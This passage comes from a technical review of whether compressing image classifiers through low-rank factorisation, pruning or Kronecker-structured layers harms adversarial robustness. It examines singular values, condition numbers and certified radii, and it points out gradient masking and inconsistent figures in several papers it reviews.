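The researchers tested two VGG networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They averaged their results over ten training runs. The VGG networks lost about 95% of their parameters, and the transformer lost between 73% and 88%.

Their main one-step attack, which they call ℓ²-FGSM, divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking the sign of each entry. Only the most sensitive pixel values then move by the full ε, so the attack is weaker than ordinary FGSM at the same ε. Jitter and Mixup each take five steps. Jitter adds random noise to the network's outputs when computing the loss, and Mixup uses the loss on progressively dimmed copies of the image. The researchers did not test the networks with PGD or AutoAttack.

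| Network and data | Attack | Ordinary | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | one-step, ε = 0.3 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
| VGG16, UCM | Jitter, ε = 0.045 | 85.05% | 67.41% | 79.81% |
| VGG16, UCM | Mixup, ε = 0.75 | 23.05% | 20.13% | 47.31% |
| Transformer, UCM | one-step, ε = 0.3 | 89.71% | 62.45% | 69.94% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | one-step, ε = 0.3 | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
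| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Mixup, ε = 0.75 | 16.12% | 38.98% | 81.26% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | one-step, ε = 0.3 | 32.09% | 30.32% | 38.05% |

At the largest ε tested for each attack, the penalty improved on plain low-rank training for every network and dataset, a more consistent result than CondLR's. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that worked best against each attack, which favours the penalised networks. For VGG16 on UCM, for instance, they used 0.075 for the one-step attack, 0.2 for Jitter and 0.15 for Mixup.

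The 81.26% accuracy under Mixup at ε = 0.75 cannot be the network's true robust accuracy. With the same penalty strength, the one-step attack reduced accuracy to 32.77% at ε = 0.3. True robust accuracy cannot rise with attack size, so it can hardly exceed 33% at ε = 0.75. Mixup must have missed adversarial examples that a simpler attack found. The paper suggests that its gains under Mixup may come from resistance to changes of scale, but does not test this.

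In a transfer test, the researchers attacked the ordinary VGG16 on UCM and tested the compressed networks on the resulting images. At ε = 1, the ordinary network scored 33.23%, the low-rank network 76.00%, and the penalised one 84.76%. The low-rank network gets most of this advantage without the penalty, presumably because the attack targeted a different set of weights. The gap of about nine points between the two compressed networks is better evidence for the penalty.

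The penalty can also help without compression. On a full-rank VGG16, a strength of 0.1 raised accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 54.96% to 68.01%, a larger gain than in the compressed network. Clean accuracy with the penalty was 92.51%. For ordinary training, one of the paper's tables gives 92.40% and another gives 94.40%. A strength of 0.01, however, reduced accuracy under attack to 48.89%. The full-rank results suggest that the penalty does more than repair damage from compression, but they do not show whether the improvement came from κ, σ_max or the overall size of the weights.

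The paper also reports higher accuracy for RobustDLRT than for CondLR on CIFAR-10, with 54.15% against 50.17% under FGSM at ε = 0.006. But the CondLR figure comes from another paper, and the uncompressed network scored 53.71% in the new experiments, compared with 46.40% in the original CondLR study. This may be because the new networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. RobustDLRT gained 0.4 points over its own baseline, while the best CondLR network had gained 5.7.

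### The same norm in fewer directions

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of the harm from compression that does not require ill-conditioning. If a matrix's Frobenius norm stays fixed but is concentrated in fewer directions, the matrix must stretch inputs more along those directions.

If a 100×100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and all its singular values are equal, each is 1. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5. The second matrix magnifies the worst perturbation five times as much as the first, but both have a pseudo-inverse condition number of 1. A penalty that only evens out the four nonzero values would therefore have no effect. If the four values were unequal, σ_max would be even larger, up to a limit of 10.

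Their theorem for a matrix of width h states that

σ_max ≤ [(1 − e) / (1 − b)] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

The number of dominant singular values is k, and e is the remaining singular values' share of the sum of all singular values. The k-th largest singular value is (1 − b) times the largest, so b measures how uneven the dominant values are, and 1/(1 − b) is the condition number of the dominant part. In this account, κ matters because a more uneven spectrum allows a larger σ_max when the norm is fixed.

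This upper bound alone does not prove that compression raises σ_max. In the example with four equal values, it gives 25 when the true σ_max is 5. A lower bound in the paper's appendix makes the argument properly:

σ_max ≥ √((1 − h·e²) / k) · ‖W‖_F

For the same example, this gives exactly 5. The lower bound is informative only if e is below 1/√h, which is 0.1 for this matrix, so the matrix must be very nearly low-rank.

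To get a bound for a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' upper bounds, with correction factors for how well the strong directions of consecutive layers line up. They tested this bound on small MNIST networks with two hidden layers, varying the layers' ranks. The bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss under attack, but the two were closely correlated (0.947).

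### Experiments with a fixed norm

To separate spectral concentration from overall scale, Barsbey and colleagues trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units and reset the layer's Frobenius norm to a constant after every step. They added a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. As they strengthened the penalty, the spectrum became more concentrated and accuracy under attack fell sharply.

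To see how the attacks worked, they compared 100 adversarial perturbations with the first layer's 20 strongest directions in a similar pair of CIFAR-10 networks. Attacks on the ordinary network used all 20, while attacks on the low-rank network concentrated on a few. The perturbations also caused a larger relative change in the low-rank network's hidden layer. In their illustration, PGD reached the network's strongest direction within six steps. A black-box attack that used only the network's scores needed about 200 steps but ended up in the same kind of direction.

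They repeated the fixed-norm test on CIFAR-10 using a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, this time imposing low rank through factorisation. Accuracy under AutoPGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, again fell as the spectrum became more concentrated. The same happened in an 18-layer residual network trained with ordinary weight decay, and AutoAttack gave similar results.

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy at every level of compression, but robust accuracy still declined with compression much as before. In these runs, PGD examples made up half of each training batch, with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel or 0.5 in Euclidean length.

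Barsbey and colleagues obtained similar results for a different form of compression, in which a few neurons rather than a few singular directions dominate each layer. They fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on photographs of house numbers with increasing pressure towards this structure. Robust accuracy fell from 38.4% to 8.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%. For another transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.0% to 82.9%. Weak pressure had little effect in either case.

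These experiments show that fixing the Frobenius norm does not protect a network from the effects of compression. They don't separate the effect of σ_max from that of κ, because concentrating a spectrum usually raises the largest singular value and lowers the small ones at the same time. The case of four equal singular values would separate them, but nuclear-norm penalties and ordinary factorisation do not produce equal values. CondLR with τ = 0 does produce them, but Savostianova and colleagues let the Frobenius norm vary.

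In a further experiment, Barsbey and colleagues fixed the weight norm at increasingly large values, without any pressure towards compression, and the networks became easier to fool. The larger scale cannot be the direct cause, because scaling up the hidden weights of their bias-free ReLU networks does not change the networks' decisions. Presumably, a network with larger weights can reach a low training loss while its margins are still small relative to those weights.

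However, only compression, not larger norms, made the networks more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single perturbation fools a network on many images. One would expect this if compression creates a few strong directions that affect every input.

### Low-rank weights that improve robustness

In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite conclusion using the same nuclear-norm penalty. They combined it with an ℓ1 penalty, which drives many weights to zero. They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on Fashion-MNIST, with attacks that could change each pixel by 0.05.

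The attacks fooled both undefended networks on nearly all the images the networks had classified correctly. The penalties reduced this share substantially, though less than adversarial training did. In the convolutional network, strengthening the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer while keeping the ℓ1 penalties fixed improved robustness further. Clean accuracy fell from 89.17% to 83.99% at the strongest setting.

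Unlike Barsbey and colleagues, Langenberg and colleagues did not hold any norm fixed. A nuclear-norm penalty pushes every nonzero singular value down at the same rate. Singular values of 5 and 1 might become 4 and 0, which lowers the rank but also reduces σ_max by a fifth. The improvement may therefore come from smaller weights rather than lower rank. In a related test by Barsbey and colleagues, a standard penalty on whole neurons first made a network slightly more robust by shrinking its weights, then less robust as the remaining weights became concentrated.

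The results also depend on the type of attack and the ℓ1 penalty. Langenberg and colleagues used attacks that limited the change to each pixel. A linear classifier's resistance to such attacks depends on the ℓ1 norm of its weights, which their second penalty reduces directly. Barsbey and colleagues mostly tested low-rank networks with Euclidean attacks and found no benefit from an ℓ1 penalty against them.

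Langenberg and colleagues also prove that low rank can help a linear classifier. If the data span only some directions, removing the part of the weights outside those directions doesn't change the output on any clean input. Under a condition on the sparsity of the weights, the removal also doesn't make pixel-bounded attacks more successful.

In the earlier example, all the data lie at (0, 1) or (0, −1) and the scores come from diag(10, 1). An attacker needs to change each coordinate by only 1/11, or about 0.09, to reach the boundary. The first coordinate is always 0 in the data, and deleting its weight raises the necessary change to 1.

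Low-rank compression can remove directions that the classifier needs. The best rank-one approximation of diag(10, 1) is diag(10, 0), which keeps the coordinate useful to the attacker and deletes the one that distinguishes the classes. The change in the theorem also reduces the rank to one, but it removes directions that the data do not use, whereas truncation removes those with the smallest singular values. Training can adapt the directions to the data, so real low-rank networks need not have this problem, but we cannot tell from the rank alone which directions remain.

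Langenberg and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered the effective rank of some weight matrices. They define effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, so a lower value means a more uneven spectrum or fewer active directions. This finding agrees with the 2018 result that adversarial training raised κ, and it makes any theory in which an even spectrum is the main source of robustness harder to defend.

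### Low-rank representations

In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) constrained the activations, the numbers a layer outputs for each image, rather than the rank of the weights. During training, they fitted an extra low-rank matrix to reproduce these activations and added its error to the loss. This pushed the activations for the whole dataset towards a low-dimensional subspace. They removed the extra matrix before testing the network.

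On CIFAR-10, a 50-layer residual network trained this way had 78.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 31.0% for an ordinary network. Both had 95.4% clean accuracy. If correct, the 78.5% result would beat the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, even though the network had no adversarial training.

The figure almost certainly reflects gradient masking. When Sanyal and colleagues made the adversarial images on the ordinary network instead, the low-rank network scored only 56.8%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one attacking a substitute, so the direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The gap is wider at ε = 20/255, where the low-rank network scored 76.6% under direct attack and 20.6% on the transferred images. The PGD attack also seems to have been weak in general, since Lee and Chandrakasan reduced an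 ordinary network's accuracy to 0.02% at half the ε at which the ordinary network here kept 31.0%.

The gains for an 18-layer network are smaller but more believable. Its accuracy under direct PGD attack rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with one constrained layer and to 37.6% with two. Transfer attacks on this network were weaker than direct ones, as expected.

The researchers also measured a ratio called the layer cushion, which suggests how low-rank activations might help. For a layer with weights W and input x, the cushion is ‖Wx‖ divided by ‖W‖_F · ‖x‖. It is large when the input lies along directions that the layer amplifies strongly. Its reciprocal is an upper limit on κ(x), the layer's relative sensitivity at that input. In the layers they plotted, training with low-rank activations generally increased the cushion. A layer can therefore become less sensitive on real inputs because the inputs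 move away from its weak directions, even if its κ stays the same.

Sanyal and colleagues also compared methods that act on the weights, using the 50-layer network and the same PGD attack. Accuracy was 43.8% with spectral normalisation, which limits σ_max, and 37.6% with a method that also concentrates the spectrum. The difference is only tentative evidence that an uneven spectrum does some harm even when σ_max is limited, because the two methods had almost the same accuracy at ε = 20/255, the researchers do not report the resulting spectral norms, and the attack was weak.

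Finally, Sanyal and colleagues built an explicit bottleneck, a low-rank linear layer that remains in the network and has the same position and rank limit as the removable matrix. Networks with this bottleneck were no more robust than ordinary ones, and sometimes less so. They attribute this to training, during which the gradients for all earlier layers must pass through the low-rank matrix before it has learned which directions to keep.

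## Experiments with pruned networks

Sparsity is the share of a network's weights that pruning sets to zero, so a network with 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Feng and colleagues argue that moderate sparsity makes a network more robust, but that extreme sparsity makes it less robust because its weight matrices become ill-conditioned. Other researchers have also found that robustness can rise with sparsity and then fall, but the evidence that ill-conditioning causes the fall is much weaker.

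### How pruning changes singular values

Removing a weight always lowers a matrix's Frobenius norm. The effect on σ_max and κ depends on the matrix:

| Rows before pruning | Rows after pruning | Frobenius norm | σ_max | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 0.1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1.005 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 10 → ∞ |
| (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1.42 → 1.41 | 1.41 → 1.41 | 10 → ∞ |
| (1, 0.9), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1.68 → 1.41 | 1.55 → 1 | 2.4 → 1 |
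| (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2 → 1.73 | 1.41 → 1.62 | 1 → 2.6 |

In the first example, pruning sets a whole row to zero. In the second, it makes two rows identical, because the two neurons differed only in their small weights. The third matrix becomes perfectly conditioned. In the last example, removing one weight raises both κ and σ_max, even though it lowers the Frobenius norm.

Feng and colleagues blame the fall in robustness on empty rows and columns, which can make κ infinite. But a neuron with an empty row outputs the same constant for every input. Deleting it and adding its constant contribution to the next layer's biases removes the empty row and the infinite κ it caused, while leaving the network's scores and adversarial examples unchanged. The infinite κ itself therefore does no harm, though the network may have suffered from losing what that neuron used to compute.

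Empty rows should also be rare in large layers at the sparsities Feng and colleagues tested, 90% and 95%. Removing 95% of the weights of a 512×512 matrix at random leaves a given row empty with probability 0.95⁵¹², or about four in a trillion. At 99% sparsity the probability is 0.6%, so about three of the 512 rows would be empty. Real pruning is not random and can remove whole neurons, so these figures show only that 90% or 95% sparsity does not by itself make empty rows likely in a layer of this size.

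Results from random matrix theory are similar. *Sharp transition of the invertibility of the adjacency matrices* (2018) identifies an empty row or column as the main reason a sparse random matrix fails to be invertible. *Invertibility of Sparse non-Hermitian matrices* (2015) proves bounds on the condition number of such matrices, so a matrix can be sparse without being extremely ill-conditioned. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023), the singular values of orthogonally initialised recurrent weights fell off more slowly as sparsity increased, so the sparser matrices had a more even spectrum.

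### Why robustness rises and then falls

The idea that moderate sparsity helps and extreme sparsity harms goes back at least to Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, robustness to both pixel-bounded and Euclidean attacks increased until the networks became very sparse. To explain the increase, they proved that removing weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant.

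That bound keeps falling as sparsity rises, so it can't explain why robustness eventually drops. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop to lost capacity, meaning that the network has too few weights left to represent what it needs. They also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier study that two of them had co-written. The fully connected network, with 98.2% sparsity, had 38.2% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 26.6% for the original, but the average distance that DeepFool had to move an image fell from 1.39 to 1.11. The pruned network was therefore more robust by one measure and less robust by the other, even though its weight matrices, and therefore κ, were the same in both tests. The convolutional network, with 99.1% sparsity, was less robust than its original by both measures.

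Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, found a similar rise and fall in robustness in networks that control simulated robots, under attacks that alter what the network observes. Robustness improved until about 40% of the weights were removed for a one-legged hopping robot, and collapsed past 50% for a two-legged walker. Their explanation, which doesn't involve conditioning, is that pruning reduces sensitivity, but removing too many weights makes the network worse at its task.

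They prove that pruning can only tighten a guarantee on how much an attack can harm the network. For each layer, the guarantee uses the smaller of the Frobenius norm and a second quantity built from the row and column sums of the absolute weights. Removing a weight can't increase either one. The title claims more than this, since pruning can increase the actual σ_max, as in the last row of the table. For that matrix, the quantity in the guarantee falls from 2 to 1.73 while σ_max rises from 1.41 to 1.62.

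Two other findings support an explanation based on capacity or training. *HYDRA* (2020) found that robustness falls faster than clean accuracy as sparsity increases, but that the decline is slower in larger networks, which have more weights left at the same sparsity. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found that the average singular value of a network's Jacobian falls as more whole filters are removed. Deep networks are easiest to train when these singular values are close to 1, so a heavily pruned network may be harder to train.

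### Layers built from small factors

In *Learning Robust and Lightweight Model through Separable Structured Transformations* (2021), Wei, Huang and colleagues tried to prevent ill-conditioning in compressed networks. A version of the paper appeared under a new title at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2022. Their method, ARLST, builds each large weight matrix as a Kronecker product of small ones. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with that entry times B. Two 64×64 factors can thus replace a 4096×4096 matrix, using 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

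The singular values of A ⊗ B are all the products of a singular value of A and one of B. The largest is therefore the product of the two largest, the smallest is the product of the two smallest, and

κ(A ⊗ B) = κ(A) · κ(B)

This is an exact equality, unlike the bound that multiplies the condition numbers of successive layers. Two factors with κ = 10 always give a layer with κ = 100, so it makes sense to control the conditioning of each factor.

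ARLST adds two penalties for this purpose, along with a third that encourages sparsity. One is proportional to ‖A‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm. The other is the square of

log(ν + det(AᵀA) / k)

where k is the number of singular values and ν is a small constant. The determinant det(AᵀA) is the product of the squared singular values, so this penalty discourages matrices in which that product is close to zero or very large.

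Neither penalty controls κ by itself. Halving a matrix reduces the Frobenius penalty without changing κ, and diag(100, 0.01) has the same determinant as the identity although its κ is 10,000. Together they can control κ, because among matrices with the same determinant, the Frobenius norm is smallest when all singular values are equal. As printed, however, the Frobenius penalty is too weak to matter. It is divided by k² and has a coefficient of only 0.0001, so for a 64×64 factor its gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times the weights.

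Wei and colleagues varied the strength of each penalty on CIFAR-10, with the other penalties switched off, and measured accuracy under PGD attack. Either penalty improved this accuracy at suitable strengths. Since neither penalty controls the condition number κ by itself, these tests do not show that better conditioning caused the improvement.

They then compared ARLST with HYDRA, which keeps the ordinary layers and learns which individual weights to remove. Both methods used adversarial training on a VGG-16 network. The attack was ten-step PGD at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

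| Data | Compression | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, PGD | ARLST, clean | ARLST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | 75.7% | 46.2% | 76.6% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100-fold | 69.8% | 40.2% | 70.0% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200-fold | 62.4% | 35.5% | 64.3% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | 10-fold | 89.2% | 52.4% | 89.6% | 52.9% |
| SVHN | 100-fold | 84.3% | 46.8% | 84.6% | 51.6% |
| SVHN | 200-fold | 32.9% | 23.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |

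ARLST's lead grows with compression, as one would expect if ill-conditioning mattered most in heavily compressed networks. The 0.1-point lead on CIFAR-10 at tenfold compression is within the variation between runs, but the two-point lead at 200-fold compression exceeds it.

The largest gap, on SVHN at 200-fold compression, is weak evidence about robustness because HYDRA's network had barely learned the task, classifying only 32.9% of clean images correctly. Of the images it had classified correctly, it remained correct under attack on about 70%, compared with 47% for ARLST. The result at 100-fold compression is more informative because the two networks had nearly the same clean accuracy. ARLST was still 4.8 points more robust there.

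Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because ARLST changes the structure of the layers as well as adding penalties. A Kronecker product of two full-rank factors has full rank even if it stores few numbers, while heavy pruning may leave a matrix with much lower rank. The structure could therefore help a network learn even without the penalties. To separate the two effects, one would have to train the same Kronecker layers at the same compression, with both penalties and with neither, and measure κ in each case.

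### A condition number penalty without σ_min

Feng and colleagues' method, TSCNC, keeps ordinary layers. It estimates how much the loss on attacked images would change if each weight disappeared, and removes the weights with the smallest effect. It then trains the remaining weights on adversarial examples with an added "condition number constraint". The theoretical case for this constraint is the inequality

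L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W)

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two class scores, and ‖W‖ is the norm of the weight matrix. Feng and colleagues take it to mean that κ must rise as pruning shrinks ‖W‖.

But L shrinks along with ‖W‖. In a linear layer, each of the two scores can change by at most ‖W‖ times the length of the perturbation, so L is at most 2‖W‖ and the left side never exceeds 1. The right side is always at least 1, so the inequality holds for every matrix and doesn't restrict κ. For diag(10, 1), the left side is about 0.5 and κ is 10, and multiplying the matrix by 0.001 changes neither number.

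Their argument avoids this only by holding the ratio of output change to input change constant while ‖W‖ shrinks. In a linear layer that ratio can't exceed ‖W‖, so it can't stay constant as ‖W‖ keeps shrinking. The proof also doesn't cover deep networks, because it assumes that a single matrix W produces the output.

The constraint itself is the sum, over the layers, of

log(τ + ‖W‖²_F)

with τ = 0.0001. This expression contains no σ_min. Feng and colleagues justify it by noting that the Frobenius norm is at least σ_max, so a small Frobenius norm keeps σ_max small. But κ also depends on σ_min, which can shrink at the same time.

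The penalty's gradient is 2W / (τ + ‖W‖²_F), a multiple of W, so a training step on the penalty alone shrinks every weight, and therefore every singular value, by the same factor. This leaves κ unchanged. The penalty can affect κ only indirectly, through the way this shrinkage interacts with the rest of training.

The penalty is therefore a form of weight decay whose relative strength increases as a layer's norm falls. Feng and colleagues also used ordinary weight decay at a strength of 0.0005. At their chosen penalty strength of 0.001, the penalty shrinks the weights more than ordinary weight decay does only in layers with a Frobenius norm below 2. Weight decay also does not generally improve conditioning. In *Parseval Networks*, it left only a few large singular values in each layer.

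The penalty did improve robustness. Feng and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10, a large residual network, on CIFAR-10 with and without it:

| Sparsity | Attack | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | PGD | 55.25% | 57.63% |
| 90% | AutoAttack | 49.92% | 54.09% |
| 95% | PGD | 51.37% | 56.32% |
| 95% | AutoAttack | 45.61% | 53.54% |

These results are strong evidence that the penalty is useful, especially since the gains are larger under AutoAttack than under PGD. The gain also nearly doubles between 90% and 95% sparsity. But the experiment doesn't show that κ produced the gain. The comparison omits clean accuracy, so the penalty may simply have helped the sparser network train. Stronger ordinary weight decay would have been a useful control.

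Feng and colleagues did measure κ in VGG-16, and found that TSCNC kept it lower throughout adversarial training than the methods they compared it with. These measurements link low κ with robustness, but the methods also differ in which weights they remove. TSCNC prunes the early layers relatively lightly, while MAD, one of the methods it outperformed, removes more than half of the weights in every layer. The table above is also for a different network, so the measurements do not show whether the penalty caused the lower κ.

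The paper's evidence that moderate sparsity helps an adversarially trained network is unreliable. In the text, WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under PGD rises from 68.68% without pruning to 72.76% at 90% sparsity, but the main results table lists 57.63% for the same network, dataset, sparsity and attack. A supplementary table lists the same 57.63% as accuracy under FGSM. The higher figures may come from a weaker attack or a different training method, but the paper doesn't explain the 15-point difference.

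### Robustness at very high sparsity

If extreme sparsity harmed networks mainly by making them ill-conditioned, one might expect robustness to fall sharply under any pruning method that does not control κ. An independent comparison suggests otherwise. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, retested published methods with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. These are their results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

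| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HYDRA | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| PwoA | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| Smallest weights, same sparsity in each layer | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Smallest weights, sparsity varied by layer | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

HARP and PwoA started from the same unpruned network, which had 49.48% robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, HARP's network had lost only four points, while PwoA's had lost more than twenty, so extreme sparsity does not have to cause a collapse in robust accuracy. HARP learns how much to prune each layer but has no penalty on κ. The benchmark does not report singular values, however, so HARP's networks might still have been well-conditioned.

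Piras and colleagues attribute much of the difference between methods to how they distribute pruning across layers. The last two rows of the table support this. Both methods remove the smallest weights, but letting sparsity vary between layers adds almost seven points at 99% sparsity, about as much as TSCNC's penalty adds at 95%. TSCNC also distributes its pruning differently, which makes its advantage over other pruning methods harder to interpret.

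They also found that the original papers often overstated robustness by relying on PGD. For the methods they could compare at similar sparsity, the published PGD accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than their own AutoAttack result. Wei and colleagues' two-point lead on CIFAR-10 was measured only with PGD. But in a smaller AutoAttack test on CIFAR-100 at 100-fold compression, ARLST still led HYDRA, with 20.8% against 17.7%.

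Newer studies also find that heavy pruning can leave robustness unchanged or improve it. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, removed its smallest weights and retrained it. Mean accuracy over five runs under PGD at ε = 0.3 was 91.2% without pruning, 92.3% at 60% sparsity and 89.6% at 80%. They did not measure singular values. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), a network pruned to 80% sparsity was more accurate than an ordinary unpruned one at nearly every strength of FGSM and PGD on two image datasets. The paper suggests that pruning leaves an attacker fewer directions to exploit.

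Barsbey and colleagues, whose theory of low-rank compression attributes adversarial vulnerability to large norms, examined the weight matrices of robustly pruned networks. They pruned an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with HARP and with a second method that regroups and removes parts of filters. Both methods limited the layers' operator norms (such as σ_max), although neither includes a term for doing so. The second method used no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't be the only reason. These results link robust pruning to smaller norms but don't show whether κ also fell.

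## Observations of orthogonal, Lipschitz-limited and adversarially trained networks

Most of the experiments so far changed κ and σ_max together. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every layer has a Lipschitz constant (σ_max) of at most 1, but κ can still vary. Researchers build such networks to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. Some use orthogonal layers, for which κ is 1. Others use capped layers, which keep σ_max at or below 1 but don't restrict the smaller singular values. If good conditioning helps by itself, orthogonal networks should be more robust than capped ones.

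### Building orthogonal and capped layers

The simplest way to cap a layer's largest singular value at 1 is spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix by that value. This turns diag(10, 1) into diag(1, 0.1) and leaves the condition number κ at 10. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) instead divides each column i of W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), these sums are 2 and 3. The rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, so it satisfies the cap and has a κ of 2.4.

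This rule favours perpendicular columns. In the example, the columns end up with lengths 0.71 and 0.82, whereas perpendicular columns would each have length 1 and pass on a stronger signal. This is presumably why Prach and Lampert's matrices were close to orthogonal after training.

One way to get exact orthogonality is the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal for every matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, so training can adjust A freely within that constraint. Another way is to repeat the correction from *Parseval Networks* with β = ½, which turns a singular value of 0.5 into 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient descent on the orthogonality penalty gives the same step with the right step size. The penalty doesn't make the weights exactly orthogonal because training takes only a few such steps between updates.

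Orthogonality is more restrictive for convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around padding preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image and flip its sign, but it cannot blur the image or detect edges. An orthogonal layer can blur or detect edges only if other channels keep the information that these operations lose.

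### From a margin to a certified radius

For a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin guarantee described earlier simplifies to

certified radius = margin / √2

Computing this radius, within which the predicted class cannot change, takes a single run of the network.

Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 image to illustrate that a larger classification margin does not imply a more distant decision boundary. An ordinary 56-layer residual network classified the image with a margin of 10.2, but the boundary was only about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, thirty times smaller, but its certified radius was about 0.24, so the boundary was guaranteed to be more than three times as far away.

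Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy against every attack of that size. The usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a margin of 0.2. The RobustBench limit allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which gives a perturbation about 12 times as long. Certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with the RobustBench figures.

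### How small singular values reduce the margin

Suppose a two-class network produces a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score. Suppose also that it has ten layers, each equal to diag(1, 0.8), and that the score is the second coordinate of the last layer's output. At the input (0, 1), each layer multiplies the signal by 0.8, so the score is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The layers have removed nearly 90% of the signal, and a later layer could restore it only if its own Lipschitz constant exceeded 1.

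Raising each layer's smaller singular value from 0.8 to 1 would raise the certified radius from 0.107 to 1. σ_max is 1 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the smaller singular value, even though κ is only 1.25 per layer. Conditioning can therefore matter in a capped network even when σ_max is fixed.

Only the certificate has become worse. With both sets of layers, the boundary is the horizontal axis, at distance 1 from the input, so an attacker needs the same perturbation to fool either network.

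The weak signal can still affect robustness through training. If the loss rewards large margins, a Lipschitz-limited network has to keep its signals strong while placing its decision boundaries far from the training images. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) notes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to find fitting the training data harder than generalising to new data. Layers that lose part of the signal could make fitting the training data harder still.

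*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* analyses the same loss of signal through gradients. Computing the gradient of a score with respect to the input means multiplying by the transpose of each layer's matrix in turn, and the cap stops any of these steps from lengthening the gradient. The gradient can therefore have length 1 only if every layer preserves its length, a property called gradient norm preservation. For a network with a single score, this property makes the certified radius equal to the true distance near the boundary.

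Orthogonal weights alone do not guarantee this property, because the activation can lose signal too. The paper proves that a capped ReLU network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear. For example, the absolute value |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but capping both layers halves the output to |x|/2.

The paper's remedy is an activation function that sorts its inputs in groups. MaxMin, the version for pairs, outputs the larger number first and the smaller one second. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The next layer can then subtract the second from the first and divide by √2 to get exactly |x|. All the singular values of the weight matrices are 1.

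ReLU can also work in a residual layer. For instance, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* also proves that if a capped network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace every weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. This justifies searching only among orthogonal weights. It does not show that poor conditioning harms such a network, because the old and new networks have the same adversarial examples, however large κ was before. For example, take diag(1, 0.001) followed by a score that depends only on the first coordinate. Replacing 0.001 with 1 lowers κ from 1,000 to 1 and has no effect on the score.

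### Orthogonal and capped layers at equal size

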